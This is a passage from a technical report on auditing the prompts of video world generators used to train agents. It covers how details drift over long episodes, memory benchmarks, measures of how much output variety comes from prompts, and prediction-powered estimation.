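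Zhu and colleagues' method trains a small network to score how useful each earlier frame is for the next chunk, and discards the lowest-scoring ones. It can also replace the long-term frames as the scene changes. Even discarding frames at random gave a higher video quality score than always discarding the oldest (79.9 against 78.4), and the trained network reached 81.2.

The rule for keeping frames matters for an audit because it affects what a world contains. Whether a van parked outside at the start is still there three minutes later can depend on that rule, which no prompt file records.

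### Why the theme survives

The text prompt x is an input to every step of the generation loop, while the opening frames eventually drop out of the calculation. A prompt for a family kitchen therefore pushes every new frame towards family kitchens in general, but it can't push towards one particular kitchen because it doesn't specify which one.

If the prompt doesn't specify a kettle's colour, the generator will almost certainly keep the colour the same while the kettle is on screen, because the recent frames show it. If the agent goes into the hall for a minute and the kitchen frames drop out of the generator's context, only the prompt and some frames of the hall remain. When the agent comes back, the generator picks a colour roughly as it would for a new kitchen. With five equally likely colours, the kettle has a 20% chance of matching its original colour.

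A generator with strong defaults can seem to have memory when it doesn't. If it makes 95% of kettles silver, a second kettle will match the first in color about 90% of the time even if no information carries over. A tester who leaves a room and returns to find everything in place has learned little about the generator's memory if everything in the room was typical. The details that vanish are the unusual ones, such as a bottle of bleach on the counter, and these are often the ones that matter in a safety audit.

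The prompt can also become out of date during an episode. Google DeepMind's opera-house prompt describes the moment just after a show has finished. Five minutes later the generator is still receiving the same sentence, so the audience might keep leaving for the rest of the episode. Similarly, if an agent walks out of the back door of a prompted kitchen, the text still describes a kitchen, which could affect the garden in ways that are hard to predict.

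### New places

When an agent enters a place that no earlier frame has shown, the generator has to create it from the prompt, the recent frames and a random draw. Each new place is another chance for a detail the prompt didn't specify.

Suppose that every newly entered room has a 1% chance of containing some hazard that no prompt mentions, such as a loose cable across the floor, and that the rooms are independent. The chance that an episode has included at least one hazard after n rooms is

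1 − 0.99ⁿ

After one room, 1% of worlds have included a hazard. After 20 rooms, 18% have, and after 100 rooms, 63%. The prompts and the audit report are the same in all three cases. To keep the share at 1% after 100 rooms, the generator could put a hazard in only one room in 10,000.

Rooms in the same world probably aren't independent, because they share a prompt and a style. A run-down house is likely to have several loose cables, while a tidy one probably has none. Suppose each room has a 2% chance of a hazard in half of the worlds and no chance in the other half, so the average is 1% per room. After 20 rooms, 17% of worlds have included a hazard, close to the 18% expected if every room had an independent 1% chance. After 100 rooms the figure is 43%, compared with 63% for independent rooms. In the extreme case, where 1% of worlds have a hazard in every room and the rest never have one,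 the share stays at 1% however many rooms the agent visits. Such clustering would also help an auditor if something in the prompt, such as the words "run-down", showed which worlds were affected.

Estimating q(x), the chance that a prompt leads to a given property, from short episodes will give too low a value for long ones unless the clustering is extreme.

### Actions and later text

Some changes in a world are deliberate. An agent chooses where to go, and in newer systems a user or another model can add text during the run.

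*Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-World-Infinity, an open system from Robbyant, a robotics company in the Ant Group, that takes this further than most. The system starts from a picture and a description of the background, and each later chunk of video also gets its own short prompt. A model that can read images, called the director, proposes events to go with the current picture, and the interface attaches each proposal to a key. For an eagle above the clouds, the proposals included a whale made of cloud passing by and the fall of twilight. The director is meant to keep supplying new objects and events so that nobody has to script the world in advance.

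Even a complete log of these events could mislead an auditor, because the director reacts to what the generator has drawn. Suppose the generator puts an unprompted handbag on the opera-house stairs. The director might propose that the character open it, and the next prompt would then call for an open handbag. An auditor reading the log might reasonably conclude that the handbag came from the text.

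Instructions given during a run also don't always work as intended. Chen, Bai and colleagues give the example of a character who is walking when the instruction changes to running. The generator's stored frames reflect the old instruction, and if they have too much influence, the character may keep walking. If the generator reprocesses all of them under the new instruction, as some existing methods do, the picture can change abruptly. Their method updates recent frames strongly and older ones only a little, so that the motion changes while the character stays the same. With a cruder method, a single command to run could change the character's face or the street behind them, which may be part of why Genie 4 drifts more after several complex edits.

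### How closely video follows its prompt over time

Researchers have measured how well long videos match their prompts, mostly in text-to-video models that build a video chunk by chunk, as world generators do. Zhu and colleagues generated 30-second videos from 128 prompts and divided each video into six five-second segments. They scored each segment with ViCLIP, a model that turns a text and a short video into embeddings and measures how similar they are. A higher score means a closer match.

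The table compares five published methods for generating long video, including the paper's own. The last column gives the average over the whole video in a separate test with four-minute videos.

| Method | Which old frames it keeps | First 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds | Loss | Average over 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Memorize | Those that a trained network scores highest | 25.28 | 24.54 | 0.74 | 24.30 |
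| Deep Forcing | The first ones and those the model relies on most | 25.28 | 24.20 | 1.08 | 23.33 |
| CausVid | The most recent | 24.62 | 22.10 | 2.52 | 21.12 |
| Rolling Forcing | The first ones and the most recent | 25.19 | 22.50 | 2.69 | 22.40 |
| Self Forcing | The most recent | 25.28 | 21.79 | 3.49 | 13.76 |

Three methods have the same score, 25.28, over the first five seconds. By the end of 30 seconds, the best has lost about 3% of its score and the worst about 14%. Over four minutes, Self Forcing's average falls to little more than half of its starting score, while Learning-to-Memorize stays within about 4% of where it began. The prompt can therefore remain a good guide to the theme for several minutes, depending on the generator.

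The videos in this test had no agent walking around in them. The model determined how the camera and characters moved, and some methods produced very little motion. Zhu and colleagues also measured how many videos contained substantial motion, and Rolling Forcing scored 35 out of 100 on the 30-second videos, compared with 58 for their own method. A video in which little happens has fewer opportunities to depart from its prompt, so an agent that kept opening doors would test a generator harder.

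Huang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Aligned KV Cache Compression for Efficient Agentic Autoregressive Video Generation*, ran a smaller test that measured how well videos matched their prompts separately from how well they matched their opening frames. They compared five ways of storing earlier frames on 96 prompts, which gave 480 videos. One method kept everything the model normally stores, and the other four compressed it to save memory. The researchers reused existing short clips from a standard benchmark, with one seed per prompt. At five points in each clip, they used CLIP, a model like ViCLIP but for still images, to compare the frame with the prompt and with the first frame.

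By the last frame, the match with the prompt had fallen by between 0.34 and 0.67 points, which the researchers call a modest decline. The differences between methods were too small to distinguish from chance. Similarity to the first frame differed clearly, at 0.94 when the model kept everything and 0.85 to 0.86 when it compressed. So compression changed how the videos ended up looking without detectably worsening their match with the prompts. Some of the difference may be legitimate movement, since a moving camera also lowers similarity to the first frame. Still, these results are what one would expect if the prompt preserves the theme and the stored frames preserve the details.

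Huang, Kou and colleagues' compression method may strengthen this effect. It finds the parts of the picture most closely linked to words in the prompt, then keeps the stored information that those parts rely on. This makes sense for following the prompt, but details the prompt doesn't mention have less protection and are probably the first to change.

All of these scores compare a video with a text, so they can only detect departures from what the text describes. Given the prompt for a family kitchen with sunlight on the table and a pan on the hob, one video might show an empty kitchen and another the same kitchen with a toddler reaching for the pan handle. Both match the prompt well. The toddler changes the embedding, so the score might move slightly, but it could move in either direction, and nobody could tell from the score what had happened. If 10,000 of these kitchen videos had an average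 score of 25, there could be a toddler beside the hob in 10 of them or in 1,000.

### Going back to a place

For an agent that explores, a more telling test is whether a place is the same when the agent returns to it. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 interactive world generators, including Genie 3 but not Genie 4, on 1,006 cases lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Each case gives the generator a starting picture and a fixed sequence of key presses. The benchmark scores how well the generator follows the keys, video quality, physical plausibility, and whether the world stays the same on a return visit. None of these scores measures how well the world matches a written prompt.

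The benchmark's drift test measures picture quality. Software rates every frame for sharpness and attractiveness, then averages the ratings over a three-second window that moves along the video one second at a time. The drift score is the drop from the best window to the worst, as a fraction of the best. Comparing only the start and the end would miss some failures, because two of the generators got worse after about five seconds and then partly recovered. The test does not measure content, so a video of a street where tanks smoothly replaced taxis could have almost no drift.

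In the return test, key presses move the camera out and back, for instance forwards and then backwards. Software builds one 3D point cloud from the outward half of the video and another from the return. One score, retention, falls when things from the first visit are missing on the return. Another, which the researchers call anti-hallucination, falls when the return contains things that weren't there before. Both scores allow for measurement noise, which the software estimates by splitting a single cloud into two random halves and measuring how far apart they are. If the two visits differ by no more than that, the score is 1. The memory score combines retention and anti-hallucination, and is high only when both are high.

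The table gives the averages of all 12 generators for runs in first-person view, followed by the memory scores of two of them. LingBot-World 2.0 is another name for LingBot-World-Infinity.

| Score out of 100 | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the keys, average | 82.6 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Visual quality, average | 71.9 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Memory, average | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
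| Memory, Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Memory, LingBot-World 2.0 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

Generators follow the keys about as well after a minute as after 15 seconds, but their memory score falls by more than a third. Visual quality also falls, though part of that fall is an artefact, because longer videos contain more windows and so tend to have a larger gap between the best and the worst. Xu and colleagues therefore advise against comparing drift scores between videos of different lengths. The memory score doesn't have this problem, although the longer cases also follow longer paths.

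Good memory in short runs didn't predict a slower decline (the rank correlation was only 0.06). Matrix-Game 3.0's score fell from 73 to 30. A developer who tests returns in 15-second clips therefore learns little about what happens after a minute.

If anything, the memory scores for first-person runs overstate how much stays the same, because they compare only shapes. The generator could light a hob or change the words on a warning sign between visits without lowering its score.

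LingBot-World-Infinity maintains its visual quality much better than its memory. Gao and colleagues ran it for an hour without a break and saw no decay in the picture, but they list long-term memory as its most fundamental limitation. When a place leaves the context and later comes back into view, the model usually generates a new version of it, so the world lasts "in appearance but not in identity". They add that characters can gradually change and that the art style may drift over very long runs. Xu and colleagues similarly found that the system's score for following the keys stayed the same from the shortest cases to the longest, while its memory score halved.

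Regenerating rooms also raises the chance that an agent meets a hazard. Suppose each newly generated room has a 1% chance of containing one, and an agent moving between two rooms makes 20 entries. With perfect memory, the chance of at least one hazard is 2%. If the generator creates a new room at every entry, the chance is 18%, as it would be for 20 different rooms. Regeneration can also remove a hazard. An agent that sees a loose cable, goes to fetch help and returns to a clear floor may learn that loose cables go away by themselves.

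Some generated worlds also let the camera pass through walls. Xu and colleagues tested whether the camera stops at solid objects and whether other simple mechanics hold. In first-person view, Genie 3 scored 61.5 out of 100, and none of the ten openly available generators reached 8. If an agent walks through the back wall of a kitchen, the generator must invent a place that the opening picture didn't show. The researchers noticed that Genie 3 let the camera through walls less often when the view included an object in the person's hand, such as a cup. Text describing the viewer as human didn't fully remove the difference, so an incidental detail of the picture had an effect that a plain statement in the prompt couldn't fully reproduce.

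### Stable pictures for a day

Researchers are quickly solving the decline in picture quality. *LongForcing* changes the last stage of training. The generator produces about 20 seconds of its own video, instead of the usual five or so, and a second model trained on long footage evaluates the whole video at once. Training can therefore correct faults that appear late. In a test with 59-second videos, this cut the average drift score at the end from 67.5 to 31.9. People who compared the videos preferred the 20-second method 72% of the time and the five-second method 16% of the time, with the rest tied.

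The longer training also improved the match with the prompt in 30-second videos, from 74.5 to 78.2, but versions trained on 10 and 15 seconds scored 63.8 and 60.9, worse than the five-second version. The 15-second version also had far more motion than any of the others, which fits the idea that videos with little movement match their prompts more easily.

The paper then samples interactive runs of up to 24 hours. Snapshots from these demonstrations show recognisable scenes and characters, but they don't show whether a place is the same when the camera returns, and the paper leaves persistent memory to future work. The paper also includes a ten-minute comparison in which LingBot-World-Infinity's colours become over-saturated and its characters change. This appears to conflict with the hour without visible decay that Gao and colleagues report. Each team chose its own examples, so the amount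 of decay probably depends on the scene.

Better training can stop picture quality from getting steadily worse because a generator can recover from a bad patch. The paper's analysis divides a run into blocks. Let b be the share of runs that are in a degraded state at the start of a block, a the chance that a good run degrades during it, and r the chance that a degraded run recovers. The share after the block is

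b′ = (1 − b) × a + b × (1 − r)

If the chance of degrading at each step (a) and the chance of recovering (r) stay constant, the share of runs that are degraded settles at a / (a + r). With a at 1% and r at 9%, it levels off at 10%, however long the runs last. Training can lower that level by making degradation rarer or recovery more likely.

The chance that an agent has met a hazard the prompt didn't mention never falls as an episode goes on. The picture may recover, but an agent that has already tripped over a cable has still had that experience, and the developer has still trained it on the result. Sharper pictures don't make the cable less likely, because a generator trained against drift should keep drawing plausible rooms for longer, and plausible rooms sometimes have cables in them. Older generators limited this by accident, since a world that dissolves into coloured noise after a minute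 contains few recognisable hazards from then on.

Suppose an agent enters a new room every ten seconds, and each room again has an independent 1% chance of containing a hazard. In a two-minute episode the agent enters 12 rooms, and 11% of worlds include at least one hazard. In an hour it enters 360 rooms, and 97% of worlds do. In 24 hours it would enter 8,640 rooms and meet about 86 hazards. If a developer raises the time limit from two minutes to an hour, the prompts stay the same, so an audit of the prompt file would give the same result.

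## Measuring how much of the variation comes from the prompts

Longer episodes contain more hazards, but these could come from the same few prompts or turn up under any prompt. An auditor can find out which by rendering each prompt with several seeds. If a kitchen prompt produces a lit hob with every seed, the prompt determines that hazard, even if it never mentions a hob. If the hob is lit with only some seeds, the hazard also depends on chance.

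### Several seeds for each prompt

In the basic experiment, the auditor takes a random sample of prompts, renders each with several fresh seeds, and records whether each world has some property. The auditor then compares worlds from the same prompt with worlds from different prompts.

Let Y be 1 if a world has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let q(X) again be the chance that prompt X produces it. The variance of Y splits into two parts:

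Var(Y) = Var(q(X)) + E[q(X)(1 − q(X))]

The first part of the variance is how much the chance of the property differs from prompt to prompt. The second is the variance when the prompt is fixed and only the seed changes, averaged over the prompts. Here is an invented example with four equally common prompts, where the property is that a person appears.

| Prompt | Chance of a person, q | Squared distance from the average | Variance between seeds, q(1 − q) |
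|---|---|---|---|
| Railway platform | 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Restaurant kitchen | 60% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Workshop | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Back yard | 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average | 50% | 0.075 | 0.175 |

The two averages in the bottom row add up to 0.25, the total variance of a property that half of the worlds have. Differences among the prompts account for 0.075 of it, or 30%. The prompt share, which measures variety in bits, is 24% for the same four prompts. The two percentages can differ, but both are 0% when every prompt has the same chance of producing the property and 100% when every chance is either 0 or 1.

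In practice nobody knows q, and the obvious way to estimate it from a few seeds makes the prompts look more important than they are. An auditor who renders r seeds per prompt sees what fraction of those r worlds contain a person. That fraction varies from prompt to prompt partly through luck, so its variance is on average

Var(q(X)) + E[q(X)(1 − q(X))] / r

With ten seeds per prompt, the variance of the prompt averages is 0.0925, and the prompts appear to account for 37% of the total variance. With two seeds they appear to account for 65%, and with one seed, all of it. A developer who renders each prompt once therefore can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the seeds by looking at a single property.

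Counting pairs removes most of this bias and needs only two seeds per prompt. The chance that both worlds from a prompt have the property is the average of q², so subtracting the square of the prevalence gives Var(q(X)). In the example, both worlds contain a person for 32.5% of prompts, and 0.325 − 0.25 = 0.075, as before.

Pairs are also useful for studying rare properties. Suppose an auditor renders 1,000 prompts with two seeds each and finds an open flame in 20 of the 2,000 worlds. If every prompt had the same 1% chance of producing a flame, the expected number of prompts with a flame under both seeds would be 0.1, so there would usually be none. If the flames always came from the same ten prompts, all ten would have one under both seeds. The auditor can therefore count the prompts with a flame under both seeds to find out whether deleting a few prompts would get rid of the flames.

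### Comparing whole worlds

Pairs work only for properties that somebody thought to check. Measuring variety in general requires a way to compare whole worlds. *Conditional Vendi Score* compares them using tables of similarities, and splits variety into a factor from the prompts and a factor from the model.

The calculation starts with a kernel, a function that takes two outputs and returns their similarity, with 1 for an output compared with itself. Applying it to every pair among n outputs gives an n × n table, K_X. Each eigenvalue of the table measures how much of it one independent pattern accounts for. Dividing the table by n makes the eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can be used as probabilities in the entropy formula. Raising e to the power of that entropy gives the Vendi score, an effective number of different outputs between 1 and n.

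The prompts get a table of their own, K_T. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry, written K_X ∘ K_T, gives a table in which two entries count as similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are similar. With H for the entropy, the two factors are

Conditional-Vendi = exp( H(K_X ∘ K_T / n) − H(K_T / n) )

Information-Vendi = exp( H(K_X / n) + H(K_T / n) − H(K_X ∘ K_T / n) )

Roughly, Conditional-Vendi is the number of different worlds that one prompt produces, and Information-Vendi is the number of kinds of world that the prompts distinguish. Their product is the Vendi score of the outputs, because their exponents sum to H(K_X / n).

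To illustrate how they behave, we can render two unrelated prompts with two seeds each and assume that any two of the resulting worlds are either identical or completely different.

| What the generator does | Vendi | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives four different worlds | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives one fixed world for each prompt | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the prompt, so the first seed always gives one world and the second another | 2 | 2 | 1 |

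One version of the prompt share is the logarithm of Information-Vendi divided by the logarithm of Vendi. It is 50%, 100% and 0% in the three rows.

Unlike the count of pairs, this method doesn't need several renders of each prompt, because it treats similar prompts as near-repeats of each other. Its result therefore depends heavily on the prompt kernel. If the kernel treats 10,000 prompts as completely unrelated and the developer renders each once, Conditional-Vendi is 1 for any generator, which is the one-seed problem again. If the kernel scores prompts for a tidy family kitchen and a restaurant kitchen during the dinner rush as nearly identical, the method counts variety that came from the prompts as the generator's.

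#### Tests with a known answer

In the paper's most useful tests, the researchers knew which way the score should move. They had Stable Diffusion XL draw up to ten kinds of animal from two sets of prompts, one that mentioned only "an animal" and one that named the species. As the number of species in the pictures grew, the ordinary Vendi score rose for both sets. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly when the prompts left the species open, but only slightly when they named it. The slight rise was presumably because backgrounds and poses still varied.

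To test the other factor, the researchers sorted captions into groups, generated an image for the centre of each group and paired every caption in the group with that image. With more groups, the captions determined more about the images, and the measured link between text and image grew, as it should.

Scores also differed a lot between subjects. For one image model, Conditional-Vendi was 82.8 for prompts about dogs and 21.3 for prompts about aeroplanes. So a single figure for a whole set of prompts can hide that the prompt determines much more of the output for some subjects than for others. An auditor of generated worlds would want separate figures for different subjects, such as kitchens and streets.

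The evidence on video is thinner. The researchers scored existing clips from three text-to-video models in eight content categories and found that both factors were lower for VideoCrafter-1 than for Open-Sora 1.2. This matched their impression that VideoCrafter's clips looked less varied and sometimes had little to do with their captions, but they had only that impression to compare the scores with, because the true amount of variety in the clips was unknown.

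#### How many samples it takes

The product table covers combinations of prompts and outputs, so with CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers for each, the combined space has about 262,000 dimensions. A few thousand samples leave most of that space empty, so nearly every pair looks unique. Adding samples is difficult because the time needed to compute all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of samples. The full score had still not settled at 25,000 samples, the most the researchers could handle.

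The paper therefore uses a truncated score, which keeps only the largest eigenvalues (10,000 of them in the experiments) and adds the same small amount to each so that they again sum to 1. This score leveled off before 15,000 samples. The paper also proves that the score's error shrinks as the sample grows, but the bound is too loose to be useful at this size. At 15,000 samples and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 144 in the logarithm of the score, even though that logarithm can't exceed 9.2. The evidence that 15,000 samples are enough is therefore the leveling off seen in the experiments.

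For two-minute episodes, 15,000 samples means 500 hours of video. A cheaper variant, Conditional-RKE, replaces the entropy with one that depends only on squared eigenvalues, and this gives a simple formula:

Conditional-RKE = (sum of squared prompt similarities) / (sum of squared products of prompt and output similarity)

This score is one over a weighted average of how similar the outputs are, where pairs with similar prompts get the most weight. It needs no eigenvalues, and its estimate stabilizes with fewer samples. But squaring shrinks small numbers the most, so a kind of world that makes up 1% of the total adds only 0.01% to the sum. A safety auditor would learn almost nothing about rare worlds from it.

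#### Subtracting the prompt

*Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2024) addresses the same problem by finding the best linear prediction of each image's embedding from its prompt's embedding, then subtracting that prediction from the image's embedding. The variation in the predictions comes from the prompts, and the remaining variation, called a Schur complement, comes from the model. The Scendi score is the effective number of different patterns in that remaining variation.

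They tested the score on images of simple 3D shapes and gave each image two captions, one naming the shapes and one with only the word "object".

| Score | One shape in the set | Two shapes | Three shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi | 5.93 | 7.03 | 9.46 |
| Scendi, captions name the shapes | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| Scendi, captions don't name them | 2.53 | 2.96 | 3.70 |

The score stayed flat when the text accounted for the shapes and rose when it didn't, as it should. Their result with images of doctors is harder to accept. They took sets of images that all showed young male doctors and changed only the captions. The score was lowest when the captions left out age and sex, and higher when the captions stated both. They read the low score as a sign of bias in the images. But the images were equally varied in every set, so a score that measured only the variation the text leaves open should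 have barely changed. The score seems to depend on how the method subtracts the text as well as on the generator.

The subtraction itself may be more useful to an auditor than the score. Ospanov and colleagues had DALL-E 3 draw animals eating fruit, removed the part of each embedding associated with the fruit, and clustered what was left. The images then grouped by animal. Applying the same method to world recordings could show an auditor which groups the generator forms on its own, without anyone listing properties first.

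### From specifications to finished texts

The transmission score asks instead how much of the variety in the prompts gets through. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, write 20 specifications for each task and then one text of about 200 words from each. They compared three kinds of specification:

- lists of four to six keywords on things like tone and perspective, with the model writing all 20 lists at once so that they differ;
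- combinations of values, where the model names four dimensions with eight options each and a program picks 20 of the 4,096 combinations to be as unlike as possible;
- random strings, which the model makes up and then uses as a seed.

| Task | Keyword lists | Combinations | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions from real users | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| Prompts with many valid answers | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.006 |
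| Arguments for a debate | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Short stories | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.003 |
| Poems | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.000 |

Random strings had almost no effect on the texts, even though every string was different. A developer who made prompts unique by adding a serial number to each would probably get the same result. Poems scored about half as high as the other tasks, so how much of the variation in prompts reaches the output also depends on what the model is making.

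#### How the estimate works, and why it is too high

Language models assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), so a text's surprise can be calculated in bits per token. The estimator calculates this twice for each text. The first calculation uses the text's probability given the specification it came from. The second uses its average probability over ten other specifications for the same task, to imitate not knowing which one it came from. The difference is the estimate of I(W;X), and dividing it by the surprise of the specifications themselves gives the score.

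Averaging over ten specifications gives a probability estimate that is correct on average but noisy. Because surprise is a logarithm of the probability, this noise makes the estimated surprise too large on average. Zhang and colleagues derive this upward bias and show that it is inversely proportional to the number of specifications.

With only ten other combinations in the average, the bias is probably very large. Once the four dimensions are fixed, there are 4,096 possible combinations, so a text can reveal at most 12 bits about which one produced it. For questions from real users, the reported difference for combinations is 1.45 bits per token. A 200-word text has at least 200 tokens, so the difference is at least 290 bits. The ten other combinations don't resemble the right one closely enough, so they all make the text look far more surprising than an average over all 4,096 would.

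The score also divides bits per token of text by bits per token of specification, although the texts are many times longer, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the variety survives. The score is better read as a measure of how much the model's choice of words depends on the specification. On that reading, the gap between meaningful specifications and random strings is still convincing.

Two other experiments in the paper do not use the estimator. One applies the seeds-by-prompts design to text. For each task, the researchers produced 20 texts from two, five or ten outlines and measured how much their embeddings differed. Texts from different outlines always differed more than texts from the same outline. Adding outlines increased the difference between outlines, while the difference within an outline stayed about the same.

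In the other experiment, the researchers made the combinations more alike by forcing them to share from one to all four dimensions. The variety of the texts fell linearly with the variety of the specifications. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the specifications cause the variety in the texts, because the researchers changed nothing else.

Video generators usually don't report the probability of a finished recording, so this estimator wouldn't work on them. It could be replaced by a matching test, in which a judge watches a recording and picks the prompt it came from out of 16 candidates. If the judge is always right, the recordings contain all 4 bits needed to identify the prompt. Frequent mistakes mean that the generator is losing some of the differences between the prompts. The result would depend on which prompts are the candidates, since it is easier to tell a kitchen from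 a beach than from another kitchen.

### What an embedding overlooks

All the embedding-based scores count two worlds as different only if their embeddings differ, and the size of that difference has little to do with how dangerous the change is. Suppose half the kitchens in a set have a lit hob and the other half are identical except that the hob is off. If the embeddings of the two versions have a similarity of 0.98, the Vendi score of the set is 1.06, barely above the score of 1 for a single repeated kitchen. If instead half the kitchens have blue walls and half have yellow, with a similarity of 0.7, the score is 1.53, so the wall colour adds about nine times as much measured variety as the lit hob.

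*Conditional Vendi Score* lists its dependence on embeddings as a limitation. For a safety question, counting pairs using a yes-or-no label for the hazard is better, although it misses hazards that nobody listed.

The prompts can also differ in ways that barely show on screen. What-If World is a benchmark described in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models. It uses 319 pairs of prompts that share a scene but differ in one physical variable. A model does well if its two videos differ in the expected way and otherwise match. None of the nine models tested scored above 52%. Models scored 14.2% on pairs that changed an object's mass and 40.4% on pairs that changed its colour or size. So an auditor who finds as many heavy boxes as light ones in the prompts has little reason to think the two kinds behave differently in the generated worlds.

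### The closest measurement on interactive generators

Nobody appears to have published a prompt share for an interactive world generator. The studies above scored texts, still images and short clips, which have no agent choosing where to go.

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *StrideWorld*. They tested 15 open generators with fixed sequences of commands, starting from pictures of 30 scenes. They first held down each command and measured how far the camera moved per step, which they call the command's stride, then used the strides to predict where a route of 8 to 14 mixed commands should end. To find out whether errors were random, they generated 240 routes per model under three different seeds and sorted every run by whether the camera stalled, ended near the predicted point, ended far from it, or moved in a way they couldn't measure.

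For the 13 generators with enough data, 53% to 83% of routes had the same outcome under all three seeds. The distance between a route's end and the prediction was typically 1.8 to 3.7 times the spread between seeds. Most of the error therefore came from the picture and the commands rather than from chance.

The paper gives the counts needed for the pair calculation for a generator called EVOKE. Depending on the pair of seeds, 22 to 29 of the 240 routes stalled under both, while 10 to 12 would have if stalls were independent of the route. By that calculation, the starting picture and the route account for between a quarter and a half of the variance in whether EVOKE stalls.

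This isn't a prompt share, because the worlds started from pictures and the measurements concern only the camera. A van could appear in one run and not in another without changing any score. The study does show that the design works on interactive generators, and that repeating the same commands doesn't guarantee the same path. The same command moved the camera by very different distances in different models, and in four of the ranked models more than a third of routes included a stall, so two episodes with identical key presses can end up in different rooms.

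### An experiment that would supply the number

A developer could measure the prompt share for a world generator in a few days. Most of the steps are routine, but actions need careful handling.

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the real prompt set, and freeze the generator, its settings and any model that rewrites the prompts.
2. Write a set of scripts, each a fixed two-minute sequence of key presses, such as walking forward for ten seconds and then turning left. Pick two at random for each prompt.
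3. Render every prompt with both scripts and two fresh seeds per script, which gives 2,000 episodes.
4. Have a video model answer a fixed list of questions about each recording, for example whether there is an open flame, without showing it the prompt. If it could read the prompt, it might fill in what the text leads it to expect. People should check a sample of the answers.
5. For each question, compare pairs of episodes.

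For pairs of the same type, let p be the share of episodes that have the property and b the share of pairs in which both do. Then (b − p²) / (p(1 − p)) is the fraction of the variance that comes from whatever the two episodes share.

| What the two episodes share | What differs | Whose influence the fraction measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and key presses | Seed | Prompt and key presses together |
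| Prompt | Key presses and seed | Prompt alone |
| Key presses | Prompt and seed | Key presses alone |

If the first fraction is much larger than the second, the prompt influences the property mainly in combination with a particular route. This could happen if a prompt always puts a stove behind the second door but only one script opens that door.

The 2,000 episodes total 67 hours, which is feasible for a video model to process. A property in 1% of worlds would appear in only about 20 episodes, so the fractions would be rough. They would be much more precise for common properties such as whether people are present.

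Each generated world needs a new seed, but the developer doesn't need to choose it. This helps because, according to *From Generation to Simulation*, papers on world models don't consistently document whether users can set the seed or reset the world, as they can in conventional simulators. A hosted service that picks its own seeds is fine for this experiment, provided that it doesn't store a world and return it when the prompt repeats. If all the prompts shared one seed, the same starting noise could give different worlds a similar layout, and the similarity would look like an effect of the key presses.

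Answering the questions separately for the first ten seconds, the first minute and the full two minutes would show whether the prompt's influence fades. If the theme lasts longer than the details, the fraction of variation that comes from the prompts should stay high for "is this a kitchen?" and fall for "is a cable lying on the floor?"

Fixed scripts are the cleanest way to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the actions, but a useful agent reacts to what it sees. It will open a door that appears in one rendering, and another rendering of the same prompt may have no door. The developer should therefore repeat the experiment with the real agent, frozen at one stage of training and acting freely. Small differences between seeds can then grow, because the agent's reactions to them change what the generator renders next. The fraction of the variation due to the prompt could be well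 below the fraction measured with scripts, and it applies only to that version of the agent.

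## Auditing prompts together with a sample of rendered worlds

An auditor who has only the prompts can guess q(x), the chance that a world rendered from prompt x has some property, but can't calculate it. If the developer renders a small random sample of the worlds, the auditor can measure the average error of the guesses and use it to correct the estimate for the whole prompt set. The corrected estimate is right on average even when the guesses are poor.

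### Correcting the predictions

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of which call for a child alone, and wants to know how many of the worlds will contain one. The auditor predicts an 80% chance for each of those 1,000 prompts and, lacking better evidence, guesses 0.2% for each of the rest.

1. Average the predictions over all 100,000 prompts. The result is 1.0%.
2. Draw 2,000 prompts at random, render a world from each, and label every recording yes or no. A lone child appears in 60 worlds, or 3.0%.
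3. Average the predictions for the same 2,000 prompts. The result is 1.2%, so the predictions were 1.8 points too low.
4. Add that error to the average from step 1. The estimate is 1.0% + 1.8% = 2.8%.

With f(x) for the prediction, y for the label (1 or 0), N for the number of prompts and n for the number of labelled worlds, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x) + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x))

where the first sum covers all the prompts and the second covers only the sample.

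The estimate is lower than the sample's 3.0% because the auditor can see that the sample had slightly too many prompts that call for a lone child. It contained 25, when a random 2,000 would contain 20 on average. Twenty of those 25 worlds had a lone child, and so did 40 of the other 1,975. The auditor's guess of 80% for the first group was good and the guess of 0.2% for the second was ten times too low, but the correction works without anyone knowing which guess was wrong.

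Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name, though survey statisticians had long used a version called the difference estimator. The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 √(σ²₍y−f₎ / n + σ²₍f₎ / N)

where the first variance is that of the errors and the second is that of the predictions. In the example this gives 2.2% to 3.4%, compared with 2.3% to 3.7% from the sample alone. Treating the predictions as if they were labels would give 1.0%, plus or minus 0.05 points, which is precise and wrong.

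Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on seven problems where they already knew the answer. The interval based on predictions alone never contained the true value. To establish that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with an image classifier's predictions and 449 without them. Across the six problems for which they counted labels, using predictions reduced the number needed by between 15% and 60%.

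### How much labelling the prompts save

Rearranging the formula shows what the prompts contribute:

estimate = 3.0% + λ × (1.0% − 1.2%)

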